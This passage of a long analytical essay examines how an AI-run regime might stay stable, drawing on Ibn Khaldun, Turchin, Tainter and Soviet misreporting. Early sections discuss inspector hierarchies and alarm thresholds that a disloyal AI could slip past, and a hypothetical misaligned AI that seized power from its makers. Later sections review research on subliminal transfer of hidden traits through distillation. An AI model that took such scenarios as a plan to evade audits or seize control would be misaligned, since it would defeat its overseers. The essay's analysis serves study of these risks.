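Every inspector can be disloyal or mistaken, so it needs an inspector too. The number of inspectors is not the main difficulty. If each inspector watches ten systems, a million workers need 100,000 inspectors, which need 10,000 of their own, and so on up to a single one at the top. The total is 111,111 inspectors, or about one for every nine workers. The Qing court, with one censor for every 27 counties, could never have afforded so many.

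But nobody inspects the system at the top. Forethought would give most control to systems that had changed little since the regime last tested them. That guards against later drift, but if those systems were flawed from the start, the whole hierarchy would depend on flawed judges. Inspectors at the same level could also check one another, as Benedictine abbeys did, though they would miss any flaw they all shared.

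Inspecting a worker can also corrupt the testers, because whatever changed its goals might change theirs. Forethought proposes that if even a few testers suspect this, they should raise the alarm, and the regime should reset both the worker and the testers. The regime would have to decide how many alarms should trigger a reset. With 100 testers who each raise a false alarm 1% of the time, at least one will do so in 63% of inspections of a loyal system. If the regime waits for three alarms, false resets fall to 8% of inspections, but a disloyal system avoids a reset unless at least three testers notice the problem and remain loyal enough to report it.

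### A misaligned ruler's own alignment problem

An AI system that took power against its makers' wishes would need loyal subordinates too, and perhaps a more capable successor. Some of Forethought's reasons for thinking a dominant institution could align its AI would also apply to such a system.

With no rivals, such a ruler would have more time than its makers had. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra by November, but the ruler could study one successor for a century. It could also use slow or weak subordinates that it understood well. Like a human government, however, it would have these advantages only after it had beaten its rivals.

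The ruler could also study its own weights. It could slightly alter a copy of itself, give the original and the altered copy the same thousands of decisions, and see where they disagreed. Its makers also had access to those weights and still failed to align it, so access alone doesn't provide understanding. The ruler's main advantage is that it could use an unaltered copy of itself as the standard in any case, while people have to describe what they want in words or examples, and may describe it wrongly.

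Even so, the ruler might not know its own goals. Gurnee and colleagues found that language models can report and deliberately reason with only a small part of what they compute. If a ruler's goals depended partly on the rest of that computation, a copy might give a sincere but mistaken account of them, and a successor built from that account would have different goals. Training is also unpredictable, so the methods that failed to give the ruler the goals its makers intended might also fail to give its successor the goals the ruler intended.

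If the ruler cared about results rather than its own position, it could avoid part of this problem by filling every post with copies of itself. But the copies would share its blind spots, so it could not rely on their votes to correct its mistakes. The ruler would also know from its own rise that a system can take power after its makers have inspected it.

A more capable successor would be the hardest to check, because the ruler would be less capable than the AI it was checking, as its makers had been when they checked the ruler. Suppose half of all candidate successors share the ruler's goals, and its audit wrongly rejects 5% of those. If the audit catches 58% of the candidates with different goals, the rate the best tool in *AuditBench* achieved, a candidate that passes has a 69% chance of sharing the ruler's goals. By the earlier calculation about handing over power, that chance would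 be high enough to justify accepting a successor that governed twice as well, but not one that governed 10% better. Accepting the smaller improvement would require an audit that caught about 90% of the candidates with different goals.

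## Loss of cohesion and rivalry within ruling groups

A ruling group can weaken because its members stop fighting for one another or start fighting each other for power. The North African judge and historian Ibn Khaldun centred *The Muqaddimah*, the introduction to history he drafted in 1377, on asabiyya, the solidarity that leads members of a group to defend each other and press their claims together. The complexity scientist Peter Turchin later expressed this idea in equations and helped develop a theory of what happens when too many people compete for high positions.

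### Ibn Khaldun's cycle

The cycle begins with desert tribes at the edge of a settled state. They own little and have no walls or police, so kinsmen survive only by protecting each other. A tribe with strong solidarity absorbs weaker neighbours, and when the nearby dynasty weakens, the tribe takes over its cities and taxes.

In Ibn Khaldun's account, a ruling group weakens after it wins power. The companions who helped the leader win expected a share of power, but he keeps it for himself and takes property they might have had. Their children regard army pay as wages, and Ibn Khaldun remarks that people rarely hire themselves out to die. The ruling people also get used to fine food, clothes and buildings, and each generation wants more than the last. Because tax revenue is limited, larger allowances mean fewer soldiers. A treasury that once paid 100 men 10 dinars each can pay only 50 men 20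 dinars each. The ruler hires tougher outsiders, who help for a time, but eventually another hardy group takes the state.

Ibn Khaldun thought that a dynasty usually did not outlast three generations of forty years each. The first generation keeps its desert toughness, the second remembers the founders and preserves some of their habits, and the third has forgotten them and needs others to defend it. He thought that a noble family's position lasted four generations. The man who builds it knows the effort it took. His son learns from him directly, his grandson relies on tradition, and his great-grandson thinks that people respect him for his birth alone, and loses the family's position.

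### Dynasties that fit and dynasties that did not

| Dynasty | Approximate period | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Almoravids (Morocco and Spain) | 1055–1147 | 92 |
| Almohads (Morocco and Spain) | 1147–1269 | 122 |
| Hafsids (Tunisia) | 1229–1574 | 345 |
| Ottomans | 1300–1922 | 622 |

The Almoravids fit the cycle well. They began as Saharan tribes united by a preacher, and under Yusuf ibn Tashfin they conquered Morocco and most of Muslim Spain. His son Ali grew up in towns and relied partly on Christian mercenaries under a Catalan commander. Ali's son Tashfin died in 1145 while fleeing the Almohads, a rival religious movement from the Atlas Mountains. Two years later, the Almohads took the capital, Marrakesh.

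The Almohads then followed a similar course. The great-grandson of their first caliph lost a decisive battle in Spain in 1212. In the late 1220s one of his successors took Marrakesh with help from Castilian cavalry and renounced the teaching of the movement's founder. The governor of Tunis stopped obeying him, and the Marinids, another Berber group, took Marrakesh in 1269.

These cases are weak evidence for the theory because Ibn Khaldun already knew how they had ended when he devised it. AramcoWorld (2006) describes how plague and his frequent moves between unstable courts shaped his outlook. Even without a cycle, many empires would be short-lived, since about 42% would end within 120 years by chance at the constant hazard Arbesman found. If most dynasties fell in their third generation, endings would cluster around 120 years, and Arbesman's data show no such cluster. Scheffer and colleagues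 did find that risk rises with age, but over about two centuries.

The Hafsids began as the Almohad governors of Tunis. Ibn Khaldun, who was born in their capital, attributed their survival to their habit of recruiting soldiers from Arab and Zanata tribes instead of from their own people, who had grown used to luxury. He thought this gave the dynasty "another, new life".

The same explanation might cover the Ottomans, who filled the Janissary corps with outsiders for about three centuries. But this recruitment had largely stopped by the early eighteenth century, and the empire lasted another two hundred years. If fresh recruits can renew a dynasty, Ibn Khaldun's theory can fit a dynasty that lasted almost any length of time, unless someone specifies in advance how many recruits are enough.

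### Territory and solidarity

A model in Peter Turchin's *Historical Dynamics* (2003) replaces luxury with geography. Turchin assumes that people on a frontier with a hostile group cooperate more, and that people far from any frontier gradually stop. If A is the size of an empire's territory and S is its average solidarity, from 0 to 1, they change as follows:

dA/dt = cAS(1 − A/h) − a

dS/dt = r(1 − A/2b)S(1 − S)

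In the first equation, solidarity helps the empire expand, at a rate set by c. Expansion slows as the empire approaches h, the limit of its reach, and neighbours constantly take back an amount a. In the second equation, r is the rate at which solidarity grows at the frontier, and b is the distance from the frontier at which it stops growing. If b is 100 kilometres, average solidarity rises until the empire extends 200 kilometres from its frontier, and falls once it is larger.

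The empire keeps expanding after that point because its solidarity, though declining, is still high. It starts to shrink when its gains no longer cover its losses to neighbours. Once it is small enough, solidarity begins to recover, but by then the neighbours may have taken everything.

Turchin also simulated the theory on a map of many regions. CoMSES's *Replica of Turchin's (2003) Metaethnic Frontier model* explains that, in this version, regions bordering another group gain solidarity, which helps them absorb their neighbours into an empire. The tutorial *Model 12* defines asabiya as cooperation within a group, including fighting for one another and punishing people who don't contribute.

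Nobody can measure how strongly medieval soldiers felt about each other. If historians infer that a group had high solidarity because it conquered its neighbours, they cannot then use solidarity to explain the conquest. Turchin's version is easier to test than Ibn Khaldun's because historians can locate frontiers without knowing which groups later built empires.

### Too many contenders

Structural-demographic theory explains how a ruling group can turn on itself even in a state that still has rivals. The sociologist Jack Goldstone set it out in *Revolution and Rebellion in the Early Modern World* (1991), and Turchin and the historian Sergey Nefedov extended it in *Secular Cycles* (2009). When population grows faster than the economy, workers compete for jobs and land, so wages fall and rents rise. Landowners and employers profit, and more families can afford an elite education and way of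 life. But the number of high offices grows slowly, so more people compete for each one. Turchin calls this elite overproduction. Some of the losers become counter-elites, who organise popular anger against the government. The state also runs short of money, partly because it has to pay and placate more people.

England before its civil war is one of Goldstone's main cases. The population grew from about 2.8 million in 1541 to 5.1 million in 1641, and builders' wages bought roughly half as much food in the early seventeenth century as they had in 1500. The number of peers rose from about 55 in 1603 to about 125 in 1628, and Oxford and Cambridge admitted record numbers of students in the 1630s. Charles I could not pay for a war against the Scots and had to call Parliament in 1640. Civil war began two years later, with nobles and gentry on both sides. The king was executed in 1649, but England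 did not break up.

Turchin combines these pressures in the Political Stress Indicator:

political stress = mass mobilisation potential × elite mobilisation potential × state fiscal distress.

Lower wages and elite incomes raise the index, and so do increases in the other ingredients. The table gives an invented example.

| Factor | Ingredient | Before | After | Factor multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
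| Mass mobilisation potential | Wages relative to output per person | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| | Share of people in towns | 50% | 60% | |
| | Share of people in their twenties | 15% | 18% | |
| Elite mobilisation potential | Elite incomes relative to output per person | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.67 |
| | Contenders per post | 2 | 3 | |
| State fiscal distress | Public debt as a share of output | 40% | 60% | 2 |
| | Share of people who distrust the government | 30% | 40% | |

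No ingredient changes by more than half, but the index rises sixfold (1.8 × 1.67 × 2). Errors also multiply, so overstating the contribution of each of the seven ingredients by 10% would make the index almost twice as high as it should be.

### The forecast for 2020

In 2010 the journal *Nature* asked scientists for forecasts of the coming decade. Turchin recalls that he already had a working model and that its results for the United States scared him. He predicted a period of major social upheaval beginning around 2020 (Chan 2020). In *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, Turchin and Korotayev (2020) later checked the prediction against an international archive of political events and found that anti-government demonstrations and riots had risen sharply in the United States, Britain and several other Western European countries.

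The forecast was a real success, since Turchin published it in advance and some people had dismissed it. But he was also one of the two people who judged it, and its wording was somewhat loose. NASW's *A perfect storm* describes it as a forecast of rapidly rising instability between 2010 and 2020, which is easier to satisfy than a forecast of an upheaval beginning around 2020. The American data in that article end in 2018, before the pandemic and the mass protests of 2020.

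Turchin also based the forecast on 50-year cycles of instability and 40- to 60-year economic cycles, according to Futurism's *2010 scientific paper predicted 2020 shitshow*. A simple rule that American unrest peaks every fifty years would have given the same date without any data on wages or elites. Because unrest rose in several countries at once, a shared cause such as the 2008 financial crisis or social media might explain much of it. The *Nature* piece was very short, and Turchin published the full model and data only later, so readers in 2010 could not check how he reached his result.

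Critics can also object to the choice of historical cases. *Secular Cycles* covers England, France, Rome and Russia, which have unusually good records, and researchers developed the theory partly from these cases. Even there, researchers need indirect measures of the theory's variables, such as trust in government, because Tudor England had no opinion polls. They also have to decide which groups count as elite, such as landowners, title-holders, graduates or lawyers.

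In the anniversary edition of his book, Goldstone writes that he had understated the role of ideology in causing revolutions, as quoted in a reader's comment on Turchin's essay about AI. People take the risks of revolution only if they also believe that their rulers are unjust and that change is possible, and the index has no term for these beliefs.

Turchin and other researchers have since assembled CrisisDB, a database of past crises, to test the theory on more cases. In his essay, Turchin writes that societies with many frustrated elites usually end up with a revolution, a civil war or both. But in *All Crises Are Unhappy in Their Own Way*, Daniel Hoyer and colleagues, including Turchin, concluded that the consequences of crises varied so much that there was no typical crisis. A database of crises also cannot show how often societies with too many elites stayed calm. To learn that, researchers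 would have to calculate the index for quiet periods too.

### Agents that luxury cannot soften

In Ibn Khaldun's account, ruling groups decline because children grow up in different conditions from their parents. An AI regime could avoid this by resetting its systems to the founding model, much as the Hafsids brought in new tribesmen, but without having to trust outsiders. If humans held the top position, their descendants might still become lazy or quarrelsome, but the army would not depend on their courage.

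MacAskill, writing for Forethought, notes that societies have changed partly because children do not inherit all their parents' values, and he cites the physicist Max Planck's idea that science advances as older scientists die. Designing citizens to approve of their government would end that kind of change. The designers might also be able to make their own convictions permanent by altering their minds, as a party loyalist might do to ensure he never wavers.

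Both arguments weaken once the regime trains more capable models to replace the old ones, because it then has generations again.

Some evidence suggests that the measured dispositions of AI models shift between generations. *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (2026) compared older and newer models from four companies on scales where a high score indicates a fault, such as flattering people in authority. The newer model scored lower in 26 of 30 comparisons after a major version change, but in only 12 of 22 after a minor release, about what chance would produce. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) found that the values of three model families became more tightly clustered in later generations.

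Neither result shows that developers lost control, since they presumably wanted less flattery. The 30 comparisons are also not independent, because several scales describe the same model. But the results suggest that a regime would need to be more careful when replacing a model than when updating one.

How far values drift would depend partly on what each new model learned from. Suppose every training run introduces a random change of size 1. If the regime always trains new models to match the original, the latest is about 1 away from it after 100 generations. If it trains each model to match its predecessor, the changes accumulate, and the hundredth model is typically about 10 away (√100), or 100 away if those changes all go in the same direction. Ibn Khaldun's noble families had the same problem, since the great-grandson never met the ancestor who built the family's prestige. An AI regime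 could keep its original model available, though an old model may be a poor teacher of skills that nobody needed in its time.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Developers often train a new model on text written by an older one, a method called distillation. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that this can pass on traits that the text doesn't mention. They told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything but numbers, then trained a second copy of the same model, the "student", on the rest. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it often named the teacher's.

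The effect can be large. In one replication, *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), a student model trained on numbers from a teacher model that favoured cats chose cats in 91.1% of its answers, compared with 2.9% for a student trained on numbers from an ordinary teacher. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found the effect in models that also process images, and notes that earlier work had passed on misaligned behaviour in this way. A regime that checked its training data for disloyal statements could therefore miss disloyalty carried in another form.

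The effect is also unreliable. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reproduced it with a prompted teacher in only one of four models. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attributed it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a training method that keeps the model's original weights fixed and trains a small set of adjustments to them. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions accompanying the question. One student named wolves about 50% of the time with the opening instructions used in training, but only about 20% of the time with instructions that called it ChatGPT.

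Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, disputed the claim that subliminal learning is an artefact. They tuned the learning rate (how much each training step changes the model) separately for each method. With about 25,800 lists of numbers, the student named cats 87% of the time when they used the smallest set of adjustments, and 3% of the time when they trained all the weights. Training all the weights also passed on the preference once they supplied far more data. They suggest that limiting how freely a model can change pushes it towards simpler solutions, which may carry the teacher's preference. A regime that restricted changes to its models as a safeguard might therefore make such transfer more likely.

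They also warn that direct questions can miss most of what a student model has picked up from its teacher. Many of their students gave their own model's name when asked for a favourite animal, but mentioned the teacher's favourite animal when asked for an ordinary story.

Training each successor from a different starting point might weaken the transfer of unwanted traits without stopping it. Cloud and colleagues found that the effect required teacher and student to share a starting point, but Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found a weaker effect even when they did not. They used the small language models Pythia and OLMo, and counted a run as a clear success if the student favoured the teacher's animal more than every student in a comparison group did.

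| Teacher and student | Clear successes | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo, which differ in design | 14% | 2.5 |

Starting the student from a different model gave less protection when the student learned from the probabilities the teacher assigned to each possible next word. Under that method, students that started from the same model as the teacher had no consistent advantage, and a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. Much of that preference passed through the probabilities the teacher gave to animal names, even though no animal appeared in the training text.

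Tang and colleagues also found that how strongly a teacher model expresses a preference only imperfectly predicts how much of it the model passes on to its students. When they rewrote the teacher's training documents in the first person, the teacher showed a stronger preference for bears, but its students showed a weaker one. A regime could have a thoroughly loyal model and still not know how loyal its successor would be.

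Nearly all these experiments concern favourite animals, and loyalty to a government is a far more complicated trait. A regime would also train successor models directly to be loyal, so the hidden transfer might have little influence by comparison. It matters most for traits that nobody knows the old model has, since nobody would train the new one not to have them.

### Setting one factor to zero

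An AI regime could decide how many systems compete for high positions, and could make most of them not want to compete. Turchin's elite mobilisation potential could then fall to zero, though copies might still form factions for other reasons. His political stress index multiplies this factor by measures of popular hardship and state debt, so the index would also be zero, however poor the population or indebted the state.

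That conclusion depends on multiplying the factors. Turchin multiplies them because, in his theory, an angry population needs leaders and organisation before it can threaten a government. If the factors were added instead, the total after the changes in the invented example would be 1.8 + 1.67 + 2, or 5.47, and removing the elite factor would leave 3.8, about 70% of the danger. Turchin's data cannot show which method is right when there are no discontented elites, because every society he studied had some. A good fit to past crises would not show this either, since sums and products can both rise before a revolution.

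The regime would also struggle to reduce elite competition to exactly zero while any capable humans wanted power, and a large increase in another factor of the index could offset a small value for elite competition. If AI systems did nearly all the work, human wages might fall to 1% of their old level relative to output per person. Mass mobilisation potential would then be 100 times as high, enough to cancel a 99% cut in elite competition. If wages and elite competition both fell to zero, the formula would require multiplying infinity by zero, which has no definite answer. The regime could support people with payments instead of wages, but the index counts only wages, so someone would have to redesign it for such an economy.

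### When human elites lose their positions

The theory applies more directly to the years in which AI replaces people who still have influence. Turchin begins his essay with horses, whose number in the United States fell from 21 million in 1900 to 3 million in 1960 as engines replaced them. Horses have no social power, so this caused no political trouble. Men without college degrees also lost ground after the 1970s, but in Turchin's view they lacked leaders who could turn their discontent into a revolution. AI now threatens the jobs of people with advanced degrees, who know how to organise.

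Turchin worries most about lawyers, a profession that produced Robespierre, Lenin and Castro. The United States had 1.5 lawyers per 1,000 people in 1970 and 4 in 2010. Starting salaries had split into two groups, with about half of those reported near $60,000, a quarter near $190,000 and almost none in between. Many of the lower-paid graduates also owed $160,000 or more. Turchin cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could automate 44% of legal work. If legal jobs fell by that share while the number of lawyers stayed the same, the number of lawyers per job would rise by about 79%.

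However, automating part of a job does not necessarily eliminate it, and cheaper legal work might attract more clients. A reader objected that Turchin's salary data were old. Turchin replied that the pattern had persisted and that the high-earning group was getting richer and smaller. He agreed with another reader that the number of young adults, which is part of his index, had already peaked, but he did not consider it the main cause of instability.

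Turchin expects the shock to last perhaps a decade and thinks governments could reduce it, for example by creating jobs or by stopping the flow of wealth from workers to the rich. A government on its way to becoming an AI regime could also wait it out, if it controlled enough force. That would depend largely on which jobs AI replaced first. If it replaced lawyers and officials first, they might win over the police and soldiers, who would still be human. If it replaced soldiers first, the displaced elites would still have grievances and organising skills, but little power in a confrontation with the regime.

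## Overextension, fiscal strain and the cost of complexity

Turchin's index includes a state's money troubles as one source of political stress, but large states also run short of money for reasons other than discontented elites. Other writers have blamed the costs of military commitments, distance and administration.

The historian Paul Kennedy argued in *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987) that military commitments tend to outgrow the economy that supports them. A state acquires territory and allies while it is rich. When other countries grow faster, it still has to defend everything it acquired, and money spent on defence can't go into investments that might have kept it ahead. Kennedy called this imperial overstretch, and Habsburg Spain was one of his cases. The anthropologist Joseph Tainter (2006), in *Social complexity and sustainability*, reports that the cost of putting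 a soldier in the field rose by 500% in the decades before 1630. Spain's debts rose by 3,000% in the century after 1556, despite the wealth of its American colonies.

The economist Kenneth Boulding argued in *Conflict and Defense* (1962) that force weakens with distance from home. Suppose an empire has a strength of 100 at its capital, a rival 4,000 kilometres away has a strength of 40, and each loses 2 points for every 100 kilometres its forces travel. The two are equally strong 3,500 kilometres from the empire's capital, so the empire can't expand beyond that point. If better roads or forward bases halve its losses, it reaches the rival's capital with a strength of 60 and wins. Boulding later thought that aircraft and missiles had made distance less important, though at least one scholar has replied that armies still need to station troops nearby.

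In *The Collapse of Complex Societies*, Tainter (1988) blamed collapse on administration, arguing that each added layer of government solves less than the one before. The rising cost of administration could ruin even a small state with no enemies, whereas overstretch depends on rivals and Boulding's effect depends on distance.

### Tainter's curve

Tainter uses "complexity" to mean the specialised offices, rules and flows of information that a society has to maintain. Societies add more of these to solve problems. They first try the solutions that take few resources and work well, so later ones take more resources and achieve less, while the earlier ones still need upkeep.

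Suppose a state spends C a year on complexity and gets back 10√C. The table shows the net benefit and how it changes if better technology doubles the yield.

| Complexity | Net benefit if the yield is 10√C | Net benefit if the yield is 20√C |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 36 |
| 25 | 25 | 75 |
| 64 | 16 | 96 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 225 | −75 | 75 |
| 400 | −200 | 0 |

With the original technology, the net benefit peaks at C = 25 and falls to zero at C = 100. Doubling the yield moves these points to 100 and 400. But if complexity grows by 2% a year, it rises from 100 to 400 in only 70 years.

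Continued invention has diminishing returns. Tainter cites an economist's observation that if research spending must grow by 4–5% a year to raise productivity by 2%, everyone will eventually have to be a scientist. AI systems could do the research instead of people, but the supply of computing and electricity would then have to keep growing.

A state well past the peak has little in reserve. A state at C = 25 can absorb a shock of 20, but one at C = 81 has a net benefit of only 9, so the same shock leaves it in deficit. Its provinces also have a reason to leave, because a province that could govern itself with a complexity of 9 would have a net benefit of 21 if the same curve applied to it. Tainter thinks expensive states collapse this way, with some regions breaking away and overtaxed peasants doing little to resist invaders.

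Tainter argues that rulers go past the peak of the curve because new problems keep arising and each solution looks affordable at the time. The people at the top also tend to get the benefits while those at the bottom pay. If rulers received the whole benefit but paid only half the cost, they would do best at C = 100, where the state as a whole gains nothing.

### Rome's army and its coins

Rome's conquests paid for themselves at first. After seizing the Macedonian treasury in 167 BC, the Romans stopped taxing themselves, and annexing Pergamon in 130 BC doubled the state budget. But Rome could plunder a province only once, and then had to pay for its garrison and governor every year. Augustus ended the policy of expansion. Trajan resumed it a century later, but his booty apparently did not cover the cost of his campaigns, and his successor Hadrian gave up Mesopotamia and Assyria.

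The army was Rome's largest expense. Augustus paid a legionary 225 denarii a year. Domitian raised this to 300, Septimius Severus to 400 and Caracalla to 600, and by 235 it had reached 750. The number of legions rose from 25 to 33 over the same period, so total basic pay for the legions, counted in denarii, more than quadrupled.

Emperors met part of this cost by putting less silver in their coins. The denarius averaged 91% silver under Domitian and 58% under Severus. Severus paid each soldier a third more coins than Domitian had, but those coins contained about 14% less silver in total, if they weighed the same as Domitian's. By the 260s, the main silver coin contained less than 5% silver. A measure of wheat that had cost half a denarius in the second century had an official price of 100 denarii in 301, which was probably below the market price.

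Between 235 and 284, Rome had at least 27 recognised emperors, and civil wars and invasions nearly destroyed the empire. Diocletian and Constantine saved it by making the government larger. The army grew from about 300,000 men before the crisis to between 500,000 and 600,000. The bureaucracy may have doubled under Diocletian, who also split the provinces into smaller ones to make it harder for governors to rebel. The state collected taxes in goods because its coins were nearly worthless. It made soldiers' sons become soldiers, and from 332 it tied tenant farmers to the land. Later in the fourth century, between a third and a half of the farmland in some provinces lay abandoned, and people at the time blamed taxes.

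Tainter concludes that Rome was paying far more just to keep what it already had, until the western empire could no longer sustain itself. The figures fit his theory, but the eastern half had much the same administration and survived the fifth century, so the burden of government can't be the whole explanation. The west was also poorer and more exposed to invasion. Diocletian's reforms may even have been worth their cost, because the western empire lasted almost two centuries after he took power.

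### Byzantine simplification

Tainter's own counterexample is the eastern empire's response to losing its richest provinces, Syria, Palestine and Egypt, to the Arabs in the seventh century. The empire could not tax its remaining subjects as Diocletian had, so it cut costs. Emperor Heraclius had already halved military pay in 616, and the government halved it again around 659. By Tainter's account, the government then gave soldiers land in return for hereditary service, which let them feed themselves, and merged provincial civil administration into the army. Cities shrank to fortified hilltops, and few people learned more than basic reading and arithmetic.

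The Byzantine Empire survived, and after 840 it nearly doubled in size. On the curve, it had moved back from a point near 100 towards the peak. Tainter credits the land grants with this recovery, and he thinks soldiers also fought better for their own farms. But historians disagree about when the grants began, and his argument depends on the timing. The Byzantines also had a weaker enemy, because the Abbasid caliphate was losing its provinces during much of the same period.

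Tainter calls such deliberate simplification "truly rare". Byzantium simplified only when the loss of its richest provinces forced it to, and most states in that position would probably have fallen.

### Why the theory is hard to test

Critics object that Tainter's idea of complexity is too loose to test. He counts offices, ranks, specialists, regulations and information, but gives no rule for adding them together. A historian who doesn't measure costs and benefits separately can claim that any fallen state had passed the peak. Tainter accepts that his ancient cases can't be tested quantitatively, because none of those societies kept the necessary records.

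His modern evidence has a related weakness. He divides American life expectancy by the share of national output spent on health, and finds that this measure of productivity fell by nearly 60% between 1930 and 1982. But life expectancy can't double every time that share doubles, so the ratio would fall even if every extra dollar were well spent.

Historians also dispute what counts as a collapse, as Roman and Palmer (2019) acknowledge in *Growth and Decline*. Their model of the Roman Empire uses army size and coin debasement, which are easier to measure. They conclude that preventing decline would have required a high degree of central control. However, army size and silver content measure military and fiscal strain, which could have grown even if Rome's administration had stayed simple.

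The theory is therefore more useful as a list of costs to look for than as a way to predict when a state will fall.

### The price of watching everyone

Surveillance is one cost to look for in an AI regime. At the 2022 prices Forethought used, a full-time AI watcher running on eight A100 chips cost about $88,000 a year, and the world had enough chips for only a few million such watchers.

The cost per watcher has since fallen more slowly than past trends suggested. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), renting an H100, a newer chip about three times as fast, cost $2.35 an hour on a one-year contract in March 2026, up from $1.70 the previous October. A watcher would need about 2.7 of these chips, which would cost $6.30 an hour, or $55,000 a year. Watching eight billion people would cost about $440 trillion a year, still more than three times the world's output. The cost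 per watcher had fallen by a factor of 1.6 in about four years. Even the slowest historical rate that Forethought cites, sixfold per decade, would have halved it.

Other prices are higher still. The October 2026 update of IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025) lists eight H100s from Amazon at $47.76 an hour, or about $16 per watcher, though this is for prepaid blocks of time. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* shows that the median price of the newest chips rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, although the mix of listings changed in between. These prices reflect a shortage and could fall when supply catches up.

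Electricity is a harder limit to overcome. Eight billion watchers would need about 21 billion H100s. At 700 watts each, these would use about 15 terawatts, more than four times the world's average electricity output. Chips would have to become far more efficient before any regime could watch everyone this closely.

But a regime could learn a great deal with much less. Schneier (2026) notes in *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance* that AI can now answer plain-language questions about video footage. Suppose a model examines one frame from each camera every ten seconds. If a frame takes 1,000 tokens (the units in which models process text and images) and a million tokens cost 10 cents, monitoring each camera costs about $315 a year. Monitoring 100 million cameras would cost about $32 billion a year, which many governments could afford today.

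### Which administrative costs would fall

Forethought sees no fundamental barrier to administering the whole world, since China already governs close to a fifth of the world's people. AI would make much of the routine work cheaper. It could translate every law into every language, answer petitions and keep land registers up to date. Rome struggled with such work. Census registration in Egypt stopped after AD 250, and officials later had to survey the land again to tax it.

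Checking information may not become cheaper at the same rate. If surveillance wrongly flagged one person in a thousand each year, a world government would have to investigate eight million false alarms. AI could dismiss many of them from records alone, but people or machines would still have to search buildings where the records were unclear. The regime would also have to inspect its own AI systems.

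Security costs depend on what attackers can do. If cheaper AI helps both the regime and its attackers, the regime may have to spend as much as before to stay just as safe. Tainter calls arms races the classic example of diminishing returns, because each side soon matches the other's improvements.

Cheap AI clerks could even increase what a government spends on checking its rules for conflicts. If rules became so easy to write that a government had 10,000 of them instead of 1,000, about 100 times as many pairs could conflict. Checking every pair would then cost ten times as much as before, even if AI cut the cost of each check to a tenth. This problem is separate from the software rot that Hanson describes, since the rules could conflict on the day they were written.

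Suppose that routine work makes up 70% of the cost of administration and AI cuts that part by 99%, while the other 30% stays the same. The total cost falls to about 31% of its original level, and further savings on routine work would hardly reduce it. On the earlier curve, cutting costs to a third means that net benefit peaks at a complexity of 225 instead of 25 and falls to zero at 900 instead of 100. If complexity grows at 2% a year, the regime would take about 110 more years to reach either point.

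An AI regime would also escape some of Rome's fiscal problems. AI soldiers would not need pay rises to stay loyal, and AI workers would not abandon their fields to avoid taxes. But a regime short of computing power could still save money in ways that cause damage later, as Roman emperors did when they debased the coinage. For example, it could test its AI systems less often, and might not notice the damage for years.

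### Stopping at the peak

A regime that ruled the whole world would have no foreign commitments that could outgrow its economy. Distance would matter only when it had to put down a revolt, and it could reduce that distance by building factories for its machines near where it might need them. But whoever controlled those factories might then use them to rebel. The regime could also stop expanding.

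Rome largely stopped expanding after Augustus, but its costs kept rising. Many of those costs came from defending the frontier against enemies and from emperors buying their soldiers' support. A world government with loyal AI soldiers would have neither expense.

Tainter would still expect an AI regime's administration to grow, because in his view new problems never end and "there is no point where the game is won". But a regime without rivals could leave more problems unsolved, which is one of his suggestions for controlling complexity. It could also repeal an old rule whenever it added a new one. If it owned the whole economy, it would bear the full cost of its administration and have no financial reason to expand it past the point where returns peak. It would have less reason to stop there if it could instead make the human population pay.

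Having no rivals also has a disadvantage, because a world government past its peak would be under less pressure to innovate its way out of decline. Tainter attributes European states' ability to sustain their growing complexity to ingenuity, which competition partly drove, and to luck in finding new lands and fuels.

An AI regime might find it harder to simplify than Byzantium did. Byzantine soldiers could live off their farms when the treasury was empty, but AI soldiers would need electricity, spare parts and replacement chips. The regime could abolish most of its offices and rules, but it would still need the industry that makes those chips unless it first learned to run on simpler machines.

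## False reports and elite defection in the Soviet collapse

A government can control its costs only if it knows what its money buys, and the Soviet leadership often did not know. Officials sent Moscow false figures for decades, and the state survived. It fell apart between 1989 and 1991, when workers, officials and whole republics stopped obeying.

### How the centre lost sight of the economy

The Soviet state owned nearly all enterprises and gave each one a quota. Managers who reported meeting it could expect bonuses and promotion, and those who fell short risked losing their jobs.

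Suppose a cotton district has to deliver 1,000 tons but grows only 950. If its chairman reports 950, he loses his bonus. If he reports 1,000, the mill that receives the cotton has to sign for 50 tons that don't exist, so he pays the mill's director to write them off as waste. Next year's quota is based on the reported 1,000 tons. If it rises by 2% and the harvest stays the same, he has to invent 70 tons. He can't go back to accurate figures without revealing that the earlier ones were false.

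False figures also compound. If the farm, district, province and republic each add 3%, Moscow receives a total about 12.6% too high (1.03⁴). It can't correct this by reducing every figure by the same percentage, because some places pad their figures more than others.

In *Forging success* (2011), the economic historian Mark Harrison found that false accounting was apparently widespread in some branches of the Soviet economy between 1943 and 1962, and that it commonly involved a conspiracy. In *Information and Command* (2002), he writes that useful information often did not exist, and that officials often concealed what did. According to his *Coercion, Compliance, and the Collapse of the Soviet Command Economy* (2002), the archives so far suggest that the planners in Moscow reported truthfully to the leadership, as they saw things. But the planners depended on figures from people who gained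 by distorting the figures.

### The Uzbek cotton affair

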